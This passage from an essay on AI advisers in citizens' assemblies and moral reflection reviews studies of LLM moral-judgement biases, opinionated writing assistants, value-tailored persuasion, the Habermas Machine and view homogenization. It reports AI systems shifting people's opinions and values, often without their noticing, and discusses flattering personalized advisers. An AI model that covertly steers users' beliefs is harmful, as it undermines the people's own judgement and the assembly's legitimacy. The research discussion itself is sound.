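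Framing also affects language models themselves. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder, 2025) compared chatbots with people on moral dilemmas. The chatbots were more inclined than people to recommend doing nothing, a tendency called omission bias. Most of them also leaned towards answering "no", so a model may say "no" when asked whether it approves of an action and "no" again when asked whether it opposes it. The researchers traced both biases to the fine-tuning that turns a language model into a chatbot.

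*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested omission bias on a larger set of cases. In one, a driver has hit a deer, which lies badly injured on the road. In the first version, a friend who knows how to kill it humanely is waiting for the driver to tell him to, and the model is asked whether the driver should. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model is asked whether the driver should stop him. If the model answers "no" both times, the deer goes on suffering in the first version and dies quickly in the second. A model that consistently favored one outcome for the deer would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other.

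The researchers put 218 such pairs to eight models. The table gives the results for four of them.

| Model | Did nothing both times | Stepped in both times | Chose the same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same family. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it often made the opposite mistake of intervening whatever the outcome.

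These rates are higher than they would be for moral questions in general because of how Lee and colleagues picked the cases. They had a language model answer each case as a follower of each of five moral theories, and kept those on which at least two theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30 per cent on those cases and 12 per cent on a random sample of the rest. This is a reason not to apply the 30 per cent figure to everyday advice. The difference is also the most worrying result in the study for anyone planning a long reflection, because the models relied most on the default where moral theories disagree.

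Suppose the citizens' adviser has a strong omission bias. It will tend to advise parliament against banning cages if the law allows them, but also against cancelling a ban that is due to start in January, so whoever sets the starting point can steer its advice.

Simple instructions did not reliably reduce omission bias. Asking the models to argue against their first answer, or to imagine the case reversed, made it worse on average. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model already leaning towards doing nothing uses the extra reasoning to justify that choice. Having the model state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias, but it also led to more cases where the model intervened in both versions of the case.

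### Whether newer models do better

Most of the models in that table are old by late-2026 standards. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 moral dilemmas, asking them 1.35 million questions in all. Each dilemma offers a choice between causing harm for a greater good and keeping to a moral rule.

Huang's method compares two forms of the same question. Let p₊ be the probability that the model favours the greater good when "yes" is the answer that favours it ("Do you approve?"), and p₋ the probability that it does so when "no" is ("Do you oppose?"). Then:

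bias = p₊ − p₋

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

A model with a settled view might favour the greater good 90 per cent of the time in both forms of the question. Its bias is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 and its stance is 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8, which is strongly in favour. Another model answers "no" nine times out of ten whatever the question, so it favours the greater good with probability 0.1 in the first form and 0.9 in the second. Its bias is −0.8 and its stance is 0. Someone who asked it only the first form would wrongly conclude that it firmly opposed the sacrifice.

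Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its reasoning mode off, had a bias of −0.91 out of a possible −1. About three-quarters of this came from favouring the word "no" and the rest from favouring whichever option came last. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed almost unbiased, at −0.08. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B and balanced everything else, Luna had a bias of 0.42 towards an affirmative verdict, whatever label stood for it. A researcher who only reversed the question would have missed this bias, the largest of its kind in the group.

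Every version that Huang tested had at least one such bias, and the newest models were not consistently better than older ones. Letting models reason at length reduced the largest effects but did not remove them all. Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting came close, and all its measured biases were small.

The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model barely favored any option and almost vanished where it strongly favored one. Like the result from Lee and colleagues, this suggests that wording affects a model's moral advice most on hard questions, which are the ones people would most want help with.

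The pull towards "yes" or "no" may matter less for the citizens, who would have conversations with their adviser instead of asking it for one-word answers. When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, two other AI systems that sorted the replies agreed on 99.3 per cent of them, and the decisions closely matched the models' ratings of the same options on a numerical scale. So the pull seems to come largely from forcing a judgement into one word. But Huang never changed the text of the dilemmas, so the experiment does not show how a model's advice would change if someone described the hen's cage differently.

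An adviser also frames a question by how settled it makes the answer look. *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State University report, describes research in which leading AI models had to choose which of several patients should receive the only available kidney. The models weighed the patients' attributes very differently from the people in earlier studies, and they showed little of the indecision that people express. A confident answer may lead a citizen who is torn between two views to think she has missed something obvious, even though the question is hard.

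### Writing with a biased assistant

Framing may be hardest to notice when an AI suggests it while someone is writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that suggested how to continue as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. People could ignore the suggestions, but the assistant still affected the opinions in their posts, and a survey afterwards found that their own views had moved towards the side it favoured.

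Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two larger experiments, with 2,582 people, on other social issues. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most people did not notice that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the change in attitudes. Telling people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect, a result that *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* cites as a sign of how vulnerable users are.

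Warnings have failed with both writing assistants and conspiracy theories, although disclosure helped on British policy questions. People find it harder to discount a sentence they have just typed than a biased speaker's remark, because the sentence reads as their own opinion, and psychologists have long found that people come to believe positions they have argued for. That could explain why the warnings about writing assistants failed, though the experiments did not establish it.

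If this explanation is right, written deliberation needs as much care as conversation. For example, a citizen might have to write a paragraph explaining her vote while an assistant offers to finish her sentences. When she types "Hens are", it could suggest "capable of suffering" or "an affordable source of protein", both of which are true. Her view would afterwards pass several of the tests for being her own, because she could give reasons for her vote and would recognise them as hers.

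### Arguments in the listener's own values

An AI can also change the frame from person to person. In psychology, Moral Foundations Theory holds that people differ in how much weight they give to values such as care, fairness, loyalty and respect for authority. An AI adviser could recommend the same egg law to one citizen because hens suffer, and to another because a decent farmer looks after the animals in his charge.

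According to beppegrillo.it, an Italian blog, a 2026 study in *Scientific Reports* tested the effect of framing in a chatbot's recommendations. The substance stayed much the same, but the arguments matched the listener's moral values more or less closely. People were more likely to accept a closely matched recommendation and were willing to pay more for the service it recommended, especially if they had definite political convictions. They also felt that the system had understood them, which made the recommendation more effective. The blog gives no sample size or effect size, so its account is evidence of the effect's direction but not its size.

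Other research makes the direction plausible. In an experiment on public spending, three chatbots gave people the same accurate information but appealed to different moral values. Compared with people who talked to the neutral chatbot, those whose chatbot's framing favoured lower spending came to prefer less of it, and those whose chatbot's framing favoured higher spending came to prefer more. *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* suggests that arguments tailored to people's values work because they "feel right", which need not involve much thought.

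Tailoring also takes almost no effort. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* used ChatGPT to write climate advertisements, with a one-sentence prompt that named the moral value to appeal to.

However, personalizing an AI's messages has often made them only slightly more persuasive. In the political experiments with 76,977 people, tailoring messages to individuals increased persuasion by less than a percentage point on average, far less than adding information did. Three experiments on climate messages, with 3,455 people, found only modest gains from appealing to each person's top moral value, partly because most liberals and conservatives had the same one, care and compassion. When researchers guessed the value wrongly, the message backfired among moderates and conservatives. GPT-4 did beat human debaters on political issues when it had personal information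 about the people it was debating, but an AI can also beat human debaters without such information.

Phrasing a conclusion in terms of a listener's values probably makes it more persuasive, but this is unlikely to be the main way an AI changes an assembly's average view. It matters more for what citizens can infer from their own reactions. In reflective equilibrium, a person tests a principle partly by whether it fits what she already values. If an adviser can phrase nearly any conclusion in terms of loyalty for one citizen and fairness for another, a citizen's feeling that a conclusion fits her values is weaker evidence that it does. She could check by asking the adviser to phrase the opposite conclusion for her. If that version also feels right, much of the feeling came from the phrasing.

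### The Habermas Machine

In a group, someone also has to write down what the group thinks. The Habermas Machine, an AI system from Google DeepMind, does this. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that rules are legitimate when everyone they affect could accept them in free and equal discussion.

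The process starts with each member of a small group privately writing an opinion on a question. A language model drafts many group statements from these opinions. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the rankings to pick the best ones. The participants then rank the leading drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system drafts revised statements from the opinions and criticisms, and the group chooses again.

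In trials with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. This preference is real but modest, since 50 per cent would mean no preference. Participants also rated the machine's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. After the process, people in the same group held more similar views, with agreement up by about eight percentage points. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results. This narrowing of views may be a good or a bad sign.

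Framing choices enter at every step of the deliberation. The people who run the process choose the question. Participants can rank only the statements the AI system drafts, so if it predicts their preferences poorly, they may never see a statement they would have liked. When the system revises a draft, it chooses which criticisms to incorporate and which only to acknowledge.

The voting rule can also change which statement a group ends up with. Suppose five citizens consider three drafts. Draft A bans cages, draft B phases them out and pays the farmers, and draft C only requires clearer labels. Three citizens rank them A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. In head-to-head votes, A beats both B and C by three to two. But if each first place earns two points and each second place one, B wins with 7 points, against 6 for A and 2 for C. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which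 always picks the draft that wins every head-to-head vote, if there is one. Here it would pick A, which two of the five citizens rank last, while counting points would pick B, a compromise that nobody ranks last. Both rules are defensible, and most citizens would not know which one had produced their group's statement.

Tessler and colleagues checked for bias by using text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, to measure how close the group statements were to each participant's opinion. Successful statements followed the majority position but also included dissenting views. This is a better test than asking participants whether a statement seems fair, since people are poor at noticing an AI's influence. But it only compares statements with what the participants wrote, so if nobody in the group thought of farm workers, for example, a statement that left them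 out would pass. The test also wouldn't catch wording that subtly made one side's view sound more reasonable than the other's.

Critics reply that this is not much like deliberation. The participants write to a machine and never have to explain themselves to anyone who disagrees, so they may agree on a text without coming to understand one another. The researchers also acknowledge that the system does not check facts or keep a discussion on topic. Another problem is that they trained it to write statements people would endorse. People may endorse a statement because it expresses a real compromise, but also because it is well written or vague enough for everyone to read in their own way. In the assembly, "the law should treat animals with proper respect" might win nearly every vote without settling anything about cages, which would leave that decision to whoever drafts the law.

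### Human facilitators frame too

The obvious defence of AI advisers is that no presentation is neutral, since every question needs some wording and every list some order. Human facilitators also bring their own opinions when they choose the examples, decide who speaks next and write the summary on the whiteboard. If the citizens would have encountered some framing anyway, it seems unfair to blame the AI for supplying it.

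This defence is right about any single conversation but weaker for a whole assembly. Suppose the 1,000 citizens sit at 100 tables, each with its own human facilitator. Each facilitator's framing moves the views at her table up or down, with a standard deviation of 6 points. If the facilitators' leanings are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the assembly's average typically moves by about 6 / √100 = 0.6 points, which would change support for a strict law by about one percentage point. If one AI system frames the question at every table and moves views 6 points towards the law, nothing cancels out, and support rises from 46 to 58 per cent.

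Human facilitators are not fully independent. They may have similar education and politics and use the same training manual. If they shared a lean of 3 points, support would rise to about 52 per cent, turning a minority into a majority without any AI. So an assembly with human facilitators could also get the wrong answer, and the difference between human and AI facilitators is one of degree.

An AI's framing is also much easier to study than a human facilitator's. Huang could put the same dilemmas to a model in dozens of forms, more than a million times in all, whereas a human facilitator would remember the last version and lose patience. A developer who finds a bias might correct it in every group at once, while retraining 100 facilitators would take months. This is a strong argument for AI facilitation where someone has tested the AI's framing and published the results.

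Without such tests, citizens have to notice the frame themselves, which would be harder with an AI. A citizen who thinks a question is loaded can tell a human facilitator, who may rephrase it. Tomaino found that people argue less with an AI's opinions, and they may also be less likely to object to its questions, though his experiments didn't test this. Citizens from tables with different facilitators might also discover over lunch that one group had talked about cramped cages and another about the price of eggs, and wonder why. If one AI advised every table, they would all have talked about the cages, and citizens would have no such difference to notice.

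## How a shared AI adviser makes conclusions alike

If every table at the assembly has the same AI, its leanings push everyone's views in the same direction. They may also make those views more alike. Homogenization is a narrowing of the spread of views or reasons across a population, and it can happen with or without a change in the average view.

### A model of the pull

The following model is only an illustration. Suppose the 1,000 citizens' ratings of animal suffering start with an average of 50 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 20. Their adviser favours 70. Each session moves every citizen a fraction w of the way from her own rating, x, to the adviser's, A:

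new rating = x + w × (A − x)

If w is 0.2, a citizen who starts at 10 moves up to 22 after one session, and one who starts at 90 moves down to 86. Each session removes a fifth of the remaining distance to the adviser's position, so about a third of the original distance is left after five sessions (0.8⁵ = 0.33).

| Sessions | Average | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 1 | 54 | 16 |
| 2 | 57.2 | 12.8 |
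| 3 | 59.8 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 61.8 | 8.2 |
| 5 | 63.4 | 6.6 |

If the ratings follow a bell curve and everyone above 50 votes for a strict law, support rises from 50 to about 98 per cent. If every citizen had moved up by 13.4 points without the narrowing, support would have risen to about 75 per cent. A parliament would probably take a 98 per cent vote as a sign that the question was easy.

The pull model predicts that people who disagree most with the adviser will move most. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with voice conversations, gives some support for this. In two of its three AI conditions, including one in which the AI had no instruction to take a side, the effect was stronger for people who had initially disagreed with the AI. If the pull model is right, the published coefficients imply that w is about 0.12 for the AI with no such instruction and 0.25 for one that did take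 a side. In the third condition, w would be about 0.06, which was not distinguishable from zero.

### Why the lost spread matters

Suppose there is a right weight for animal suffering and each citizen's rating typically misses it by 20 points. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, like the leanings of independent facilitators, and the average of 1,000 ratings typically misses by only 20 / √1,000 = 0.6 points. Errors that people share do not cancel. If every pair of people has errors that correlate at ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), then n people are worth only as many independent judges as this formula gives:

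effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 people and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten. It can never exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here, so even a million people with the same correlation would count as about ten.

The formula comes from comparing the variance of an average of correlated judgements with that of an average of independent ones. It assumes that everyone's errors are about equally large, that every pair is equally correlated, that the group takes a simple average, and that errors are as likely to be too high as too low. It also assumes that there is a right answer, so people who doubt that moral questions have one can't use the number. They may still want to keep some dissenters, since a society that has made a mistake needs somebody who disagrees.

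In the pull model, advice can make each person's judgement more accurate while making the group's average less accurate. Suppose the adviser's position also typically misses by 20 points, and its error is unrelated to the citizens' errors. After five sessions, each rating is about one-third the citizen's own first judgement and two-thirds the adviser's position. Mixing the two independent judgements cuts each citizen's typical error from 20 points to 15. But the average of all 1,000 ratings now typically misses by about 13 points instead of 0.6, because every rating includes two-thirds of the adviser's error.

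### Ideas and writing

An early experiment on fiction found the same split between individual gain and collective loss. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some wrote alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea and some for up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories written with access to five ideas 8.1 per cent more novel and 9 per cent more useful (closer to something a publisher could develop) than those written alone. Stories by the least creative writers improved most.

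The stories written with AI ideas were also more like one another. On a similarity scale from 0 to 100, they scored 0.87 points higher with one idea and 0.72 higher with up to five. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so these increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 per cent of that range. The writers had anchored on what the AI gave them, and choosing among several ideas did not remove the effect.

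Later work found that writing about opinions narrowed when people used AI. *Reactive Writers* (2026) analysed about 1,290 writing sessions and reports that people who wrote with an AI assistant covered a narrower and systematically different set of topics than people who wrote alone. In an experiment described in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and extensive use of AI raised the share of essays that stayed neutral by 68.9 per cent. An AI judge classified the essays, and this comparison included only about 70 people.

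The paper on that experiment concludes that the AI-written essays did not convey the writers' actual opinions. So text can become more alike while beliefs stay as varied as before. This is still a problem if the assembly collects written statements, because when a citizen who feels strongly about hens hands in a balanced essay without having changed her mind, whoever reads the statements will count one fewer strong view.

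### Values and moral judgements

The evidence that people's values themselves become more alike is weaker. The most direct test is *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), in which 200 Americans read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it and filled in a questionnaire about their values. They did this three times, with a different dilemma each time. Before writing the second piece of advice, 150 of them talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed to act as a "thinking partner" and never recommend an answer. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations in the dilemma.

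All three AI models shifted people's priorities towards personal interests, such as their own success, and away from social ones. The shift was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations larger than among people who only read the text. By the third dilemma, which everyone tackled without AI, the shift had almost disappeared. The conversations took longer than the reading, so part of the effect may come from the extra time.

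The participants moved in the same direction, but they did not detectably become more alike in which values they favoured or in the advice they gave. Their advice borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations, which differed because people had asked different questions. After the third dilemma, the spread of people's value profiles did fall relative to the comparison group, but only in how strongly they favoured some values over others. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest convergence. It also had no group without AI text.

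The data from Lyu and colleagues fit the pull model even less well. Among people who talked to the rule-based AI, average rule-based inclination rose by 0.83, so under that model its spread should have shrunk. The spread was 0.87 before the conversations, 0.84 straight after and 0.94 two weeks later. Among people who talked to the outcome-based AI, the spread of outcome-based inclination grew from 0.78 to 0.95 and then to 1.05. Hewitt and colleagues also found no narrowing after ordinary conversations about policy, even though six AI models moved people's opinions in similar ways.

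One explanation is that people differ in how far they follow an adviser. Suppose half the citizens ignore it and the other half move 40 per cent of the way towards its view in each session. After five sessions the average is about 59 and the spread about 17, because the followers have gathered near 70 while the rest are still scattered.

The AI may also push people by similar amounts in one direction instead of pulling them towards a single point. The spread of their views then stays the same, but everyone has acquired the same error. An organizer who checked only whether citizens still disagreed would see nothing wrong.

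### How alike the advisers are

Citizens could still get independent advice from AI if different models gave different advice. Research on this compares the models' outputs but doesn't measure what people come to believe after hearing them.

The closest evidence on moral reasons comes from *Argument Collapse* (2026), which compares arguments by people and by AI models on the same questions. In debates from the New York Times, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique within their debate, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models' arguments. Models from different companies repeatedly made the same main points. Prompting them for more variety helped only partly. A typical model still recovered 50 to 55 per cent of the distinct human arguments, and often missed the narrower ones that came from a particular situation. In a debate about cages, an AI would be sure to mention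 animal welfare and food prices, but it might well leave out what a former slaughterhouse worker would say about his own job.

Models also make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, while human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula above, three models with that correlation count as about 1.2 independent models.

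The training that makes chatbots agreeable may partly explain why their answers are alike. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, found that ten copies of one small model count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and that using 40 copies made no real difference. They also compared models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model to give the kind of answer people prefer. In one comparison, the correlation between copies' errors rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after this training. Across four different families of models, the correlation was 0.40, which still limits them to the equivalent of at most 2.5 independent forecasters. The test questions were built around popular misconceptions, which may exaggerate the overlap.

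Some agreement between models is expected, since any two competent advisers will agree that hens can feel pain. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that a claim that models agree too much depends on two choices: how often independent models ought to agree, and which models and questions to compare. In forecasting, correlated errors are a reasonable measure because the outcome shows which forecasts were wrong. On moral questions, a researcher can count how often models agree but has to decide how much of that agreement is excessive.

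### When a model learns from the people it has influenced

The pull model gives the adviser a fixed position, but real AI models learn from human text and feedback, which AI increasingly influences. Developers also increasingly train models on AI-generated text, according to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025). Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop could entrench a population's beliefs, including false ones.

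The loop counts the same opinion twice. Suppose a citizen tells the adviser that she leans towards a strict law. The adviser adds her opinion to everyone else's and reports that citizens are leaning that way. She becomes more confident because she takes this as independent support, though it includes her own opinion. The adviser then records her greater confidence and passes it on to the others, who become more confident in the same way.

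In the mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI estimate some quantity. Each person keeps making her own noisy observations of it, and the people do not talk to one another. The AI gives each person's stated belief a weight λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight λ₂. Each time confidence passes from the people to the AI and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this number is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially while new observations add confidence only steadily, so the group becomes certain of a wrong value.

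With 100 people, the danger begins when both weights exceed 0.1, so even people who heavily discount the AI's opinion could be affected. With the assembly's 1,000 citizens, it begins at about 0.03. Qiu and colleagues point out that trust may fall as a group grows, so large groups are not necessarily in danger. But the assembly's adviser summarizes what other citizens think, so the loop could run within a single weekend without anyone retraining the model.

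Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in text, using 100 AI agents with opinions taken from real Reddit posts on four subjects, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the agents consulted an "authority" that could see all their opinions and reported a combined view. On all four subjects, the agents converged near one end of the scale or the other, although an adviser that only summarizes the group might be expected to draw everyone to the middle. In one run, their average view moved from about 0.5, a balanced position, to around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, the agents and the authority all ran on the same small model, and the agents received no new evidence, which made convergence easy.

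*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a different result from another simulation of group discussion, in which an AI instructed to be neutral pulled groups with extreme views back towards balance. Where a simulated group ends up seems to depend heavily on how the researchers set up the AI, and neither simulation shows where real people would end up.

Qiu and colleagues took their data on people from WildChat, a record of how 167,062 users talked to versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They then checked whether the trend bent suddenly on the dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one, since most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three dates they could test.

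The rest of the evidence is mixed. Over the whole period, the variety of these concepts fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, after allowing for individual differences, all six measures pointed towards less variety, but only two were statistically significant. People's questions to a chatbot are also a loose guide to their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues describe the findings as early-stage evidence and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

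### In defence of convergence

People can come to agree without being harmed. Most of the world now agrees that slavery is wrong, and few people want the old range of opinion back. If the AI adviser is right about hens, a narrower range of views means fewer citizens are mistaken.

Human deliberation narrows views too. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, notes that disagreement typically shrinks in citizens' assemblies as people combine their perspectives. Flechtner compared this with 1,980 discussions among groups of five AI agents on 12 citizens' assembly topics. The AI groups started with about a third of the human groups' diversity, and their views spread out slightly as they talked. So narrowing alone doesn't show that a deliberation was bad. Human groups seem to start with a wide range of views, which the AI groups lacked.

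The effective-number formula also gives some support for using an adviser, because human errors already overlap. If the citizens' errors correlate at 0.1 before they meet any AI, their average typically misses by about 6.4 points rather than 0.6. In the pull model, an adviser would then make the assembly more accurate if its typical error were below about 9 points, which only requires it to be a little over twice as accurate as a single citizen.

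This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the citizens', which is doubtful for a system trained on human writing. Spiro found that human forecasting errors from before ChatGPT's release varied across five subject areas in closely the same way as the models' errors, though five areas are very few. Across all the questions, the human crowd's error score was 0.084, where 0 is perfect, and the best of the three models scored 0.161. Newer models may well beat the crowd on forecasts, but nobody can calculate either score for judgments about the moral weight of a hen, so the citizens would have to take the adviser's accuracy on trust.

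AI might also make people's views more varied. *More Is Not More* (2026) found, in simulations, that models with different architectures cover largely separate regions of opinion. This seems to conflict with the evidence that models make the same errors and repeat the same arguments, but the studies measured different things, and models could share factual errors while differing on matters of taste. Personalized advisers could also push people's views apart, particularly if they flatter their users.

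More variety of this kind may not improve reflection. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, the AI affected the simulated groups most when the researchers tailored it to each user. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalizing a model only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. The forum post *Risks from AI persuasion* describes a future in which people fear manipulation by somebody else's AI, so they let themselves and their children see only material that matches their ideology. Society would then contain many views, but the groups holding them would be isolated and could no longer reason together.

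### Good reasons or one source

When the correct answer eventually becomes known, researchers can separate learning from copying. Spiro looked at 179 questions on Metaculus, a forecasting website, that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards both the AI models' predictions and the actual outcomes. Once Spiro allowed for the outcomes, the extra movement towards the models' predictions was small and not statistically significant, and the forecasts were as spread out as before. However, the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and its second measurement came from as early as February 2023, when many forecasters had probably not begun to use AI.

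For a moral question, the most useful test is again to give two assemblies opposite advisers, one favouring 70 and the other 30. If the citizens just follow their adviser, the pull model predicts averages of about 63 and 37 after five sessions, each with a narrow spread. If good reasons are changing their minds, both assemblies should move towards the same answer, whichever adviser they have. Because AI models share so many habits, the country would also need a third assembly that heard the same evidence from people. Agreement among all three would be much better evidence than a 98 per cent vote in one, although all three could still share a prejudice of their time.

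Researchers could also examine the citizens' reasons. Flechtner uses the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "animals feel pain as we do", and rank the possible policies. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how similar their ratings are (c) and how similar their rankings are (p), both as correlations. Then:

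index = 1 − 2 × the average of |c − p|

Suppose two citizens' rankings correlate at 0.9 but their considerations correlate at 0.1. The difference is 0.8, so they score 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6, because they agree on the law but not on the reasons for it. If their considerations correlate at 0.8 and their rankings at 0.7, they score 0.8. Citizens who disagree about both can also score well, so agreement in itself doesn't raise the score.

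But the index would not detect a persuasive adviser's influence. If two citizens take both their considerations and their rankings from the same AI, both correlations are close to 1 and so is the index. Flechtner reports that earlier research found the index robust to group conformity and to framing by experts. That research did not cover the harder case of an AI that supplies nearly all of the reasons as well as the conclusion.

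A new fact would test such citizens better, much as new cases test moral understanding. Suppose that after the vote they learn, without the adviser's help, that hens die more often in some cage-free barns than in cages. Those who supported the law because cages cause suffering should become less sure, while those who think confinement is wrong in itself should hardly change their minds. Citizens who had only accepted the adviser's verdict would have to ask it what the fact implied.

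## Which parts of moral reflection AI can speed up

The weekend assembly assumes that a year of moral deliberation can fit into two days if an AI does enough of the work. An AI could certainly shorten some of that year, since nobody needs months to learn how hens feel pain if an AI can explain the research in an hour. It is less clear that an AI could replace the family arguments and farm visits between meetings, or the time citizens need to get used to the idea that they might be wrong.

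### How long the reflection would take

In 2018, MacAskill suggested to the organization 80,000 Hours that humanity spend 10,000 years on moral reflection, based on his judgment of what that reflection would be worth. If humanity lasts one billion years, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000 of its history. That is equivalent to about seven hours in an eighty-year life, which most people would happily spend choosing a career.

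His more recent work treats the long reflection as one version of viatopia, which Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines as a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future looks like. MacAskill compares it to the position of a teenager who doesn't know what she wants to do with her life but knows that a good education will keep her options open. A society in viatopia would avoid catastrophe, keep many futures possible and arrange its debates so that better arguments tend to win, and none of this requires a particular number of years.

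Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* leaves the length of reflection open. Reflection might take thousands of years if the decision-makers want to go through the whole process themselves and won't defer to AI advisers, or it might take only months. Much of the difference between MacAskill's early and late estimates therefore depends on how far people defer to AI.

Torges thinks the shorter estimates assume, by analogy, that if AI can compress a century of intellectual progress into a decade, it would compress reflection too. He objects that "reflection" covers two processes, learning and becoming, and that AI can greatly speed up only one of them.

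### Learning and becoming

Torges uses "learning" to mean forming more accurate beliefs about facts. AI can help enormously here, because many copies can look for arguments and evidence at the same time. People can then accept the results on trust, which takes no time, or work to understand them, which takes longer, though AI can speed that up too. Torges expects deference to become normal, because AI systems will keep turning out to be right and people who defer quickly will tend to do better than those who don't.

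Becoming means changing what one values and how one decides. Suppose a citizen gives animal suffering a weight of 40 out of 100. Her AI adviser simulates her a million times and reports that, after ten years of reflection, nearly every simulated version of her settles on 80. She has learned something about herself, but she still cares about animal suffering only as much as before. To care more, she would have to go through whatever changed the simulated versions.

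Torges uses stranger examples. An AI might tell a man that, with enough reflection, he would want to fill the universe with a particular crystal, or that he would lose his desire for revenge. But the man doesn't value the crystal now, and he still wants revenge. In *What Are Universities For When AI Can Think?* (2026), the philosopher Herman Cappelen makes a similar point about education, that nobody can adopt a view on another person's behalf, however well they think.

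Predictions don't help either, according to Torges. Suppose the adviser tells the citizen before she votes, "You will vote for the strict law." The prediction can be reliable only if it stays true once she has heard it. Either she would have voted that way anyway, and the prediction has saved her no thinking, or she votes that way because she heard it, and the prediction has determined her decision.

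A person could hand a whole moral decision to an AI. But one AI might act on her present values, another on the values she would have after ten years of reflection, and a third on the moral truth, if there is one. She would have to choose among them, which is the question she was trying to avoid. Torges therefore thinks that AI can contribute to who she becomes only as a friend, teacher or artist does, by encouraging her, warning her and showing her things.

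The experiments on moral judgement seem to contradict Torges, since Lyu and colleagues' chatbots changed people's moral inclinations very quickly. Torges could answer that these people had not become different people, since a different adviser would have moved them the other way just as quickly. This seems right, but it makes the danger worse than if moral change simply could not be hurried. An organizer in a hurry can produce a fast change in values that looks the same as a slow one when the weekend ends.

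Torges's distinction also limits how much time AI can save. Let b be the share of a reflection that AI can't speed up, and suppose AI makes the rest k times faster. Then:

new length = old length × (b + (1 − b) / k)

The part of a process that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole can go, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If becoming takes up 10 per cent of a 10,000-year reflection, and AI makes everything else a million times faster, the reflection still lasts just over 1,000 years. To finish in six months, becoming could take up at most 0.005 per cent of the original time.

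The formula assumes that the two parts happen one after the other, and 10,000 years may be a poor starting point because ten billion people can change at once. Torges thinks that becoming happens on the timescale of a human life. If so, a reasonable guess for the whole reflection would be decades, far shorter than MacAskill's first figure and far longer than a few months. That could be too short if societies change their values partly because younger people replace older ones. It could also be too long, since some people change after one visit to a slaughterhouse, and AI might give many people experiences as powerful as that.

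### Which wiser self?

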